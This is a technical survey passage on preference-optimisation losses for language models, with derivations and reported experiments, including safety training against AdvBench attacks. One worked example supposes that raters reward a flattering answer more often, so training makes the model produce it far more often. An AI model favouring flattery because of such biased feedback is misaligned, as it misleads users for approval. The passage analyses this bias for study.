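InfoNCA asks which of several responses came from the target policy. Its name comes from InfoNCE, a version of noise-contrastive estimation with more than two classes. Imagine a batch of K responses to one prompt, with one drawn from π* and the others from π_ref, in random order. If response i is the one from π*, the probability of the whole batch is

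[π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)] × π_ref(y_1|x) × … × π_ref(y_K|x)

The product of reference probabilities is the same for every i, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Z(x) cancels too, because each ratio π*/π_ref contains it once. The probability that response i came from π* is therefore the softmax weight w_i. The model predicts it with a softmax over implicit rewards, and cross-entropy gives

L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i log[exp(r_θ(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r_θ(x, y_j))]

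With K = 2 and τ approaching zero, the preferred response has all the weight, so the loss becomes

−log[exp(r_w)/(exp(r_w) + exp(r_l))] = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

This is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, while Chen and colleagues derived it without assuming anything about how people choose.

With scores of 1.386 for A and 0 for B, and τ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. InfoNCA is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.386, which gives A its optimal probability of 0.8. The loss at that point is 0.500, the entropy of the weights, and not zero as Chen and colleagues write. As τ approaches zero, the minimum loss also approaches zero, but the reward gap needed to reach it grows without limit.

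*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) uses dispreferred responses differently, as samples for estimating a normalising constant. Its method, MC-PO, selects these samples with a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure instead of using the ones supplied by the dataset.

### Absolute and relative likelihood

The gradient shows where each loss pulls the implicit rewards. Gradient descent on the NCA loss changes the log-probability of response i with a weight of

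β[w_i σ(−r_θ) − (1/K) σ(r_θ)]

where a positive value raises it. Since σ(r_θ)/σ(−r_θ) = exp(r_θ), this weight is zero when

r_θ(x, y_i) = log(K w_i)

Each response therefore has its own target, whereas DPO has a target only for the difference between the two. In the running example, the targets are log 1.6 = 0.470 and log 0.4 = −0.916, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy. For a pair with τ near zero, the preferred response has a target of log 2, about 0.693, and the loss pushes the dispreferred response down without limit.

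The next table gives the gradient weights of both losses for the reward pairs used earlier, leaving out the common factor β. A plus sign means that training raises the response's probability.

| r_w, r_l | DPO, preferred | DPO, dispreferred | NCA, preferred | NCA, dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +0.500 | −0.500 | +0.250 | −0.250 |
| 1, −1 | +0.119 | −0.119 | −0.097 | −0.134 |
| −1, −3 | +0.119 | −0.119 | +0.597 | −0.024 |
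| −4, −6 | +0.119 | −0.119 | +0.973 | −0.001 |
| 3, −3 | +0.002 | −0.002 | −0.429 | −0.024 |

If both rewards fall by the same amount, DPO's gradient weights stay the same, while NCA pushes the preferred response up harder. But NCA pushes the preferred response down once its reward exceeds log 2. BCE without an offset keeps pushing good responses up at any reward, because it never treats them as noise.

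Chen and colleagues suggest that preferred responses lose likelihood mainly because DPO focuses on differences. The DPO loss permits this fall but does not require it. The fall is partly caused by a drop in the average reward over reference samples. *ACPO* (2026) found a related pattern in models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the preferred responses' reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, so they were still more likely than at the start. The dispreferred responses' reward fell to about −25.

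NCA's target for the highest-scoring response is never negative, because the largest of K weights is at least 1/K. Even when all K responses are terrible, NCA therefore raises the probability of the best one, or leaves it unchanged if all the scores are equal. Scores of 1 and 2 give the same targets as scores of 8 and 9, because the softmax depends only on differences.

The size of the target depends on β. At a reward of log 2, a response is twice as likely as under the reference model if β = 1, about 1,000 (2^10) times as likely if β = 0.1, and 2^100 times as likely if β = 0.01. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* sets β to 0.01 in its example so that the "absolute likelihood term dominates". But β scales the reward in all three terms of the pair loss, so a smaller β only moves the target further away, without giving any term more weight.

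### What the optimality proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that both losses lead to π* if the model can represent any policy and has unlimited data. Their proof for NCA assumes β = 1, since it defines π_θ as π_ref exp(r_θ), but their experiments used β = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

InfoNCA's result still holds for other values of β, but with a temperature of βτ. The loss is lowest when r_θ equals r/τ plus any function of the prompt, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/(βτ)), which is the optimal policy for that temperature. In the running example with β = 0.5, A gets a probability of 0.941 instead of 0.8.

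NCA's result does not survive in the same way. At β = 0.5, implicit rewards of 0.470 and −0.916 would require probabilities of 1.28 for A and 0.08 for B, which sum to 1.36. When β is below 1, the required probabilities always sum to more than one unless every response to the prompt has the same score. The policy with the lowest loss gives A about 0.925, which matches neither π* nor InfoNCA's solution. Adding an offset to the logit would repair this:

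c(x) = β log Z′(x) − log Z(x)

where Z′(x) is the average of exp(r/(βτ)) over the reference model's responses. The offset is 0.154 at β = 0.5 and 0.401 at β = 0.1. NCA therefore absorbs the partition function completely only at β = 1, and at other values a part that depends on the prompt remains. In a log of long responses, this remainder is as hard to notice as the limit on the pointwise classifier's rewards.

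The proof also assumes that the responses come from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's answers come from various language models. This doesn't change InfoNCA's optimum, because every batch favours the same differences in reward whichever model wrote the responses. It does change NCA's targets, because averaging exp(r/τ) over other models' answers gives a different Z(x).

A small K biases NCA as well, even when β = 1. Suppose each batch in the running example contains K independent draws from the reference model. NCA then gives A a probability of 0.65 with K = 2 and 0.736 with K = 4, approaching 0.8 only as K grows. When a batch contains only copies of A, each copy has a target of zero, as if A were an average response. InfoNCA gives A a probability of 0.8 for any K of at least 2.

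### One response per prompt

Jung and colleagues write that NCA needs several responses to each prompt and so cannot learn directly from user feedback. For the K-response loss, they are right. With K = 1, the only response has a softmax weight of 1 whatever its score, so the loss is

−log σ(r_θ) − log σ(−r_θ)

This is lowest at r_θ = 0, so training leaves the response's probability where it started.

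In NCA's pair loss, the partition function Z(x) enters through the weight on the term that stands for samples from the target policy. Jung and colleagues instead trace the problem to the sum over both responses, which they say requires Z(x), but that sum is the noise term, a plain average that doesn't need it.

No term of the pair loss contains more than one response, however. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), which uses NCA to train models on mathematical reasoning, relies on this to analyse each response's training separately. One can therefore apply the formula to an unpaired log:

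- good: −log σ(r_θ) − ½ log σ(−r_θ)
- bad: −½ log σ(−r_θ)

To see what this assumes, let q(x) be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that users would rate good. Take as the target the reference model's responses given that they earn a thumbs-up, π_ref(y|x) P(good | x, y)/q(x). The derivation of NCA then gives

- good: −(1/q(x)) log σ(r_θ) − log σ(−r_θ)
- bad: −log σ(−r_θ)

With q(x) = ½, these are twice the terms of the pair loss. Using the pair loss on single ratings therefore assumes that half of the reference model's responses to every prompt are good. If the true share is 80%, a response that always earns a thumbs-up should have a target of log 1.25 = 0.223, but the pair loss gives it log 2 = 0.693. If users like every response to a prompt 80% of the time, the pair loss gives each one a target of log 1.6, although the reference model is already optimal and the targets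 should be zero.

NCA can thus train on single ratings if q(x) comes from another source, such as a learned function of the prompt or one estimate for the whole log. A single rating per prompt does not determine q(x), just as it does not determine the pointwise model's offset. The target also favors A less strongly than in the earlier calculations, giving it a probability of 0.615 when the thumbs-up rates are 80% and 50%.

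### Tests with scored responses

In experiments published in 2024, Chen and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained it on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each. GPT-4 had scored every response from 0 to 10. They evaluated the trained models on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, and on AlpacaEval, which measures the percentage of wins. Human raters also compared some of the models with the DPO model.

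| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 6.45 | 85.20 | |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | |
| DPO, best response and a random other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

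InfoNCA did best on both automatic tests, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. NCA beat DPO only on MT-bench, where IPO, a paired method that replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error, came within 0.07 of NCA. GPT-4 supplied both the training scores and the test verdicts, which may favour methods that follow its scores closely. The human raters liked DPO trained on three pairs per prompt about as much as NCA and slightly more than InfoNCA, so part of the gain comes from using all four responses.

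Chen and colleagues attribute their results to their methods' ability to use all the information in the scores. At their default setting of τ = 0.01, however, the scores do little more than identify the best response. A response that scores half a point higher than another gets e^50 times the weight, or about 148 times if the scores are first divided by ten. InfoNCA then works much like a classifier that picks the best of four responses.

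They also varied the number of responses, always keeping the highest-scoring one:

| Method and test | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

Adding inferior responses generally helped, even though the best response stayed the same. The additional comparisons are a likelier explanation than the one Chen and colleagues give, which is that more responses improve the estimate of Z(x). InfoNCA's target doesn't depend on Z(x), yet InfoNCA gained more than NCA on both tests.

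Another test removed the reference model by replacing the log-ratio in r_θ with β log π_θ. MT-bench scores fell to 4.65 for InfoNCA and 5.82 for NCA, both below the score before alignment. NCA scored higher here, but its absolute target is only meaningful if the reward is zero for a response whose probability hasn't changed. Adding an imitation loss raised the scores to 7.15 for InfoNCA and 6.88 for NCA, still below the versions with a reference model.

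### Tests on reasoning

Chen and colleagues then compared NCA with DPO on pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. They trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B. The table gives some of the eight scores and the average over all eight. GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv contain school-level word problems, MATH contains harder mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | 7B start | 7B DPO | 7B NCA | 8×7B start | 8×7B DPO | 8×7B NCA |
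|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Average of eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the smaller model, nearly all of NCA's lead over DPO comes from the three sets of word problems, and NCA made programming slightly worse. On the larger model, NCA improved the average by only 1.6 points, and most of its lead over DPO is due to DPO making the model worse.

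The preferred responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. Chen and colleagues connect this to the scores because the preferred response in reasoning data is often the correct solution, so making it less likely should do more harm than in open-ended conversation. They recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, and DPO for tasks such as summarisation and role-play, where the data record only which of two answers people liked more.

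The experiment does not isolate that cause. Both methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, and Chen and colleagues found elsewhere that DPO can collapse at some settings where NCA still works. A lower learning rate or a different β might have prevented much of DPO's decline.

### Later tests by other groups

The difference in likelihood also appeared in speech generation, but its link to quality did not. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, to prefer expert speech to its own output. The expert speech came from either human recordings or a stronger speech model. The table shows the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong and the average change in the expert speech's log-probability per token, both at β = 0.1.

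| Expert | Loss | Word errors | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 3.87 | 0 |
| Human recordings | DPO | 4.59 | −0.348 |
| Human recordings | NCA | 3.76 | +0.033 |
| Synthetic speech | DPO | 3.27 | −0.318 |
| Synthetic speech | NCA | 3.62 | +0.038 |

With human recordings, the results fit Chen and colleagues' account. NCA made 96% of the expert sequences more likely, while DPO made none more likely, and only DPO made the speech harder to understand. With synthetic speech, DPO again made the expert sequences less likely but produced fewer errors than NCA. So a falling likelihood for preferred responses is not a reliable sign of worse output.

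The small rise under NCA roughly matches its target. At β = 0.1, a reward of log 2 corresponds to a total increase of 6.93 in log-probability, or 0.033 per token for a 210-token sequence. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the target increase ten times as large, but with human recordings the measured rise was only 0.061.

NCA also tolerated different settings in this experiment. With human recordings and β = 0.01, DPO's word error rate rose to 29.78%, while NCA's was 3.67%. Vu and colleagues tested only two values of β and caution that the same β may not produce equally strong updates under different losses.

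Like NCA, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) limits the fall in likelihood, but it keeps a paired loss and normalises the rewards. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the normalised version preserved existing abilities better than ordinary DPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it improved the quality of the generated text but scored slightly lower on other benchmarks.

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for NCA comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned each of eight losses over at least six values of β and four learning rates. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on UltraFeedback pairs, scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard with DPO and 15.1 with NCA, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On Mistral-7B, all four paired losses beat all four pointwise ones, including NCA, on every measure. On the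 easier task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference ones 91.8% of the time when the model was trained with NCA and 91.2% when it was trained with DPO.

In mathematics, where Chen and colleagues found NCA's clearest advantage, paired losses still matched or beat pointwise ones in tests with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These tests used different models and training data from the 2024 experiments, so they are not an exact replication, but they weaken the case for choosing NCA for reasoning by default.

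Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses do worse because they also control the absolute level of the rewards. A pointwise loss keeps shifting all the rewards on a prompt up or down, even after the model has ranked the responses correctly. DPO's two gradient weights cancel, so it makes no such shifts and can concentrate on pairs that are still in the wrong order. If so, paired losses should do better mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity both to rank the responses and to control the reward level, and on very hard ones it has too little for either loss to do well. The results on Llama and Mistral fit this pattern, and the group's controlled experiments support it, but they tested only fixed datasets of pairs.

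## What the trained model converges to

Results from experiments on fixed datasets depend on both the policy that a loss targets and how close one training run gets to it. To separate the two, one can work out which policy each loss would produce with unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. For a single prompt, let p+(y) be the distribution of responses labelled good and p−(y) the distribution of those labelled bad.

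### Two targets

Give the averages over good and bad responses equal weight, and write f for the logit of response y. That response contributes

−p+(y) log σ(f) − p−(y) log σ(−f)

to the expected BCE loss. This is lowest when σ(f) = p+(y)/(p+(y) + p−(y)), so the best logit is log[p+(y)/p−(y)]. The classifier learns a density ratio over responses, as distribution matching does over prompts. Since the logit is r_θ − δ, the policy becomes

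π(y) = π_ref(y) [p+(y)/p−(y)]^(1/β) / Z_R

where Z_R is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the required reward shift at δ* = −β log Z_R. Call this the ratio policy.

Suppose the classifier is trained to distinguish good responses from samples of the reference model, as in noise-contrastive estimation. Its optimal logit is log[p+(y)/π_ref(y)]. If β = 1, the implicit reward equals this logit when π_θ = p+. Since p+ already sums to one, no shift is needed.

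For example, take β = 1 and two responses with these probabilities:

| Response | p+ | p− | π_ref | π_ref × p+/p− | Good against bad | Good against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

DPO also converges to the ratio policy if each pair combines a good response and a bad one drawn independently. Given a pair of different responses y and y′, the probability that y is the good one is

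p+(y)p−(y′) / [p+(y)p−(y′) + p+(y′)p−(y)] = σ(log[p+(y)/p−(y)] − log[p+(y′)/p−(y′)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p+/p−) as the reward. In the limit, DPO on such pairs produces the same model as BCE with the right shift, but DPO doesn't need a shift.

### Which target a developer wants

If the responses come from the reference model and users rate all of them, p+ is proportional to π_ref times the thumbs-up rate, as in NCA's target for single ratings. The ratio policy uses the odds of a thumbs-up instead of the rate. When the rate is σ(r), the odds are exp(r), so the ratio policy is the optimal policy for the KL-penalised reward objective.

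In the example, users like A 80% of the time and B 20%. They would approve of 50% of the reference model's answers, 68% of p+'s and 76% of the ratio policy's. A developer who wants the most approval would prefer the ratio policy, and can adjust it through β.

The usual values of β make the ratio policy extreme, however. Suppose two equally common answers have thumbs-up rates of 80% and 70%. At β = 0.1, the ratio policy produces the better one about 219 times as often as the other, while p+ splits them 53% to 47%. p+ is the safer target for requests such as a poem or a list of names, where the developer wants to keep the range of acceptable answers. Further rounds of training can also sharpen p+. In the first example, if users rated answers from the model that had reached p+, a second round would raise the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.94.

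### When BCO's shift is the right one

BCO sets δ to the midpoint of the average rewards of good and bad responses. Whether this equals δ* follows from a short calculation, though Jung and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. At the ratio policy, each implicit reward is log[p+(y)/p−(y)] + δ*. Its average is KL(p+ ‖ p−) + δ* over good responses and −KL(p− ‖ p+) + δ* over bad ones, so the midpoint is

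δ = δ* + ½ [KL(p+ ‖ p−) − KL(p− ‖ p+)]

BCO's shift is therefore exact only if the two divergences are equal. They are equal in the table's example, where p− is the mirror image of p+. Both divergences are 0.832, and δ = δ* = −0.754. In the running example, with thumbs-up rates of 80% and 50%, the divergences are 0.234 and 0.223. This difference is why BCO's estimate there was −0.292 rather than −0.297.

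The error grows when good answers are varied and bad ones are nearly all alike. Let p+ = (0.5, 0.5) and p− = (0.01, 0.99), with the same reference model and β = 1. The divergences are then 1.614 and 0.637, so the midpoint is 0.49 too high at the ratio policy. Training with BCO's rule converges to a policy that gives A a probability of about 0.94 instead of 0.99. With many prompts, even if the divergences were equal, δ would match only the average of the shifts that the prompts require, provided that the good and bad responses come from the same mix of prompts.

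### Direct density ratio optimization

In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) aim to reach p+ using both good and bad labels. They want a statistically consistent method, meaning that the learned model approaches the true distribution as the data grow. They argue that DPO lacks this property because real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

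DDRO avoids the problem by not modelling comparisons, but it does not recover the cycle either. If the three responses are equally common, each wins half of its comparisons. Marking winners good and losers bad then makes p+ and p− both uniform, so DDRO converges to a uniform policy. DPO converges to the same policy if its reference model is uniform.

DDRO replaces the preference model with an assumption about the data:

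π_ref(y|x) = q p+(y|x) + (1 − q) p−(y|x)

Here q is the share of the reference model's responses that people rate good, and it must be the same for every prompt. The assumption holds if the reference model wrote the responses, raters labelled all of them, and no prompt was easier than another. Rearranging it gives p−/p+ in terms of π_ref/p+. Putting π_θ in place of p+ then gives the model's estimate of that ratio:

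g_θ = (π_ref/π_θ − q)/(1 − q)

The loss is the average of log(1 + g_θ) over good responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g_θ) over bad ones, which is the BCE loss with −log g_θ as the logit. The classifier again learns log(p+/p−), but the logit depends on the policy through a different formula, so the policy converges to p+. With q = ½ in the example, a policy of (0.8, 0.2) gives g_θ = 0.25 for A and 4 for B, the correct values of p−/p+.

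Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the expected squared error between the learned policy and p+ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller set of labels. The proof assumes finite sets of prompts and responses, no KL penalty, and estimated ratios within a bounded range. The error vanishes only if the model can represent p+. The bound also contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest non-zero probability that p+ gives any response. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability ½, m is at most about 10^−60, so the factor is at least 10^120 and no realistic amount of data could make the bound informative.

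Supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone also converges to p+, without bad labels or the assumption about π_ref. DDRO's advantage must therefore come from learning more from a limited dataset. This is plausible because, under the assumption, bad responses also carry information about p+. But the experiments do not compare DDRO with supervised fine-tuning on the good responses, so they do not show whether the bad labels helped.

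### What stabilising the loss changes

In preliminary runs, Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient. The case q = ½ shows how these can arise. Let u be π_θ/π_ref. The loss on good responses is then −log u plus a constant, which is ordinary imitation, while training pushes bad responses down with a weight of u/(2 − u). This weight is 1 at the start, 19 when u = 1.9 and infinite when u = 2. A 200-token response doubles in probability when its tokens become only 0.35% more likely on average, so u can quickly get close to 2 during training.

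Higuchi and Suzuki apply the log-sigmoid function to each term of the loss to suppress the spikes. This changes where the loss is lowest. In the two-response example, the minimum moves from answering A with probability 0.8 to always answering A. The published objective includes a KL penalty that could keep the model from going that far, but Higuchi and Suzuki left it out of the gradient, again for stability. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency theorem does not cover the modified loss used in the experiments.

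They propose to estimate p+/π_ref instead of p−/p+. Under the same assumption, p+/π_ref can never exceed 1/q, whereas p−/p+ is infinite for any response that occurs only among the bad ones. With β = 1, their loss, RDRO, is

- good: −log σ(r_θ) − q log σ(−r_θ)
- bad: −(1 − q) log σ(−r_θ)

This is the version of NCA for single ratings from the previous section, with the same q for every prompt. The terms are rescaled because RDRO averages good and bad responses separately. Training raises a good response's probability only until it reaches 1/q times its starting value, and no example's weight exceeds 1.

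RDRO's error bound does not contain 1/m², but it is still weak for long text because it limits the squared difference between absolute probabilities. If neither p+ nor the trained model gives any response a probability above 10^−60, that squared difference is at most 10^−120, whatever the model has learned.

### Experiments with density ratios

Higuchi and Suzuki trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on UF-G, an unpaired version of UltraFeedback. On LLaMA 7B, DDRO solved 9.9% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 8.2% for BCO and 5.9% for KTO. KTO scored highest on AlpacaEval for every model. Higuchi and Suzuki call its lead over DDRO slight, but it was 14 to 15 percentage points. On paired data split into single examples, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points, and the other scores were mostly close.

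Takahashi and colleagues used newer models and repeated each run three times. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. MIX-14K has a good and a bad response for every prompt, and DPO trained on the original pairs. UF-G has only one response per prompt.

| Model | Dataset | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | UF-G | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | |
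| Llama 3 3B | UF-G | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | |
| Llama 3 8B | UF-G | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MIX-14K | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | MIX-14K | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MIX-14K | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's lead over both other unpaired methods was statistically significant only for the two Llama models on UF-G. KTO's position reversed between the two groups' experiments on that dataset, perhaps partly because the learning rates differed. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DDRO, while Takahashi and colleagues trained every method at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The models and judges also differed.

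Takahashi and colleagues set q to the share of good labels in each dataset, 0.39 and 0.5, and found that other values made little difference. They interpret this as robustness. Because the wrong q leads to a policy other than p+, the result also suggests that RDRO's gains do not depend on reaching p+ exactly.

### Alignment losses as divergence estimates

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, start from the lowest value that each loss can reach. A classifier's best possible loss depends on how far apart the two classes are, so it measures the distance between p+ and p−. They match KTO to the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of |p+ − p−| over all responses. BCO corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), the average KL divergence of p+ and p− from their equal mixture:

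- KTO: lowest loss = 1 − TV
- BCO: lowest loss = log 4 − 2 JS

For DPO they prove only a lower bound in terms of total variation. They also derive the policies that attain these minima, which are the ratio policy for BCO and, for KTO, a policy that eliminates every response more common among the bad labels than among the good ones. They could not prove a similar result for DPO, but the calculation above gives one for independently drawn pairs.

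The policy's probabilities must sum to one, which constrains the implicit rewards, but the proofs assume that the logit can take any value for each response. In the two-response example, TV is 0.6, so KTO's minimum loss should be 0.4. But A's probability can at most double, which limits its implicit reward to β log 2, and KTO's reference point is never negative. The loss therefore can't fall below 0.6 at β = 1, or below 0.69 at β = 0.1. BCO reaches its predicted minimum, 1.001, because the midpoint shift happens to be exact in this example. In general, its proof derives the required logits before normalising the policy, and normalising moves every logit away from its required value unless δ = δ*.

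Haldar and colleagues use the theory to design a new loss, KLDO, which estimates KL(p+ ‖ p−):

L_KLDO = −(average of r_θ over good responses) + log(average of exp(r_θ) over bad responses)

Adding the same number to every reward leaves this loss unchanged, so KLDO does not need a δ. Differences between prompts still matter. The model trained with KLDO again converges to the ratio policy.

Their experiments concern safety. In the training data, the good response to a harmful prompt is a stock refusal and the bad one is harmful text. For a safe prompt, the good response is a helpful answer and the bad one is the same refusal. The table shows what percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark succeeded after training.

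| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

BCO and KLDO did best overall, which Haldar and colleagues attribute to divergences that remain sensitive when p+ and p− are far apart. But refusals and harmful answers hardly overlap, so TV and JS are close to their maximum on every harmful prompt, and all four losses favour the same policy of refusing. The differences in the table are therefore more likely to come from how training proceeds under each loss than from the policy each loss favours. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), which extends the divergence account to reinforcement learning, also leaves open which divergence is best and notes that each may train differently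 on finite data.

A model that resists attacks can still be less useful. Llama 2 trained with BCO blocked every attack, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to ordinary prompts over those of the KLDO-trained model only 32% of the time.

Haldar and colleagues also measured how far apart safe and harmful prompts lie in a model's internal representations. The greater the distance, the fewer attacks succeeded (the correlation with the logarithm of the attack rate was −0.44). This supports the theory only indirectly, because the theory concerns the distance between good and bad responses to one prompt. A model has to recognise harmful prompts to refuse them, so any successful refusal training could produce the same separation. The choice of data had a clearer effect. On Llama 3.2 1B, training on the refusal data led to attack rates 30% to 59% lower, depending on the method, than training on ordinary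 preference data, in which both answers to a safe prompt are helpful.

### Whether the labels represent p+ and p−

All these results describe the distributions that the labels came from. By "true human preference", Takahashi and colleagues mean the distribution defined by an annotator, not a preference that all people share. How closely p+ and p− reflect what users want depends on who wrote the responses and which responses received a rating.

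Suppose another model wrote the logged responses and produced A only 10% of the time. With thumbs-up rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, B still makes up 69% of the good labels because it was so common. A method that reaches p+ would therefore usually write the answer most users dislike. The ratio policy still gives A a probability of 0.94, because the logging model's probabilities appear in both p+ and p− and cancel. DDRO and RDRO rule this case out by assumption, but their experiments do not meet the assumption, since UltraFeedback's answers came from various other models.

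The assumption that q is constant also fails in ordinary logs, where some prompts are easier than others. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that q can vary and suggest estimating it for each prompt with a small separate model.

Selective rating can distort both targets. Suppose answers A and B each please half of their readers, but B flatters them, and a pleased reader of B is three times as likely to leave a rating as any other reader. B then receives 75% of the good labels and 50% of the bad ones. At β = 1, both the ratio policy and p+ give B a probability of 0.75, although the two answers are equally good. At β = 0.1, the ratio policy produces B about 59,000 times as often as A. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the model's estimate of this preference more precise but does not remove the bias.

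## Expectation-maximization objectives for positive, negative or mixed feedback

A model can learn p+, the distribution of responses labelled good, just by imitating those responses. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn p+ from the bad responses instead. Its method, preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization (PMPO), can use good labels, bad labels or both, and doesn't need paired responses. PMPO extends the reinforcement learning method from *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), or MPO, which is named for its use of a prior over the policy's parameters.

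### From the chance of success to weighted imitation

PMPO starts from the probability that a policy's response to a prompt earns a good label, and maximises its logarithm:

J(π) = log Σ_y π(y|x) P(good | x, y)

Expectation-maximization (EM) improves this objective in two alternating steps. It introduces an auxiliary distribution h(y|x) over responses. For any h,

J(π) = (average over h of log[π(y|x) P(good | x, y) / h(y|x)]) + KL(h ‖ π(·|x, good))

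where π(y|x, good) is the distribution of the policy's own good responses. The KL term is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on J.

The E-step holds the policy at π_ref and chooses the h that makes the bound exact. That requires a KL term of zero, so h must be the distribution of the reference model's good responses. Bayes' rule gives

h(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) P(good | x, y) / q(x) = p+(y|x)

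where q(x) is again the share of the reference model's responses that are good.

The M-step holds h at p+ and chooses the policy that maximises the bound. Only log π_θ depends on the policy, so the quantity to maximise is

average over p+ of log π_θ(y|x) = average over π_ref of [P(good | x, y)/q(x)] log π_θ(y|x)

The M-step trains the model to imitate the reference samples, weighting each by its probability of being good. If every label is either good or bad, the bad samples get zero weight, and the M-step becomes supervised fine-tuning on the good ones.

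For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are always good and the third is always bad, so q = 0.8. The E-step gives (0.625, 0.375, 0), and a policy that matches this distribution always gives a good response.

When labels are uncertain, one round shifts only part of the probability to the better response. In the running example, with thumbs-up rates of 80% for A and 50% for B, the first round raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.615. If each result becomes the next reference model, the second round raises it to 0.719 and the third to 0.804. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref P(good)^k. This is the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is log P(good) and β = 1/k, so adding rounds has the same effect as lowering β.

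### Where the negative term comes from

To use the bad examples, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace P(good | x, y) in the E-step with 1 − P(bad | x, y). The M-step objective then splits in two:

average over p+ of log π_θ = (1/q) × (average over π_ref of log π_θ) − ((1 − q)/q) × (average over p− of log π_θ)

The first average covers everything the reference model writes, and equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant. Multiplying the whole expression by q/(1 − q) leaves the best policy for the prompt unchanged and gives

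−(average over p− of log π_θ) − [1/(1 − q)] KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Maximising this objective makes bad responses less likely while keeping the policy close to the reference model. The KL term follows from the algebra. The good responses are those left in the reference model's output after the bad ones are removed, so the objective has to include the reference model's output.

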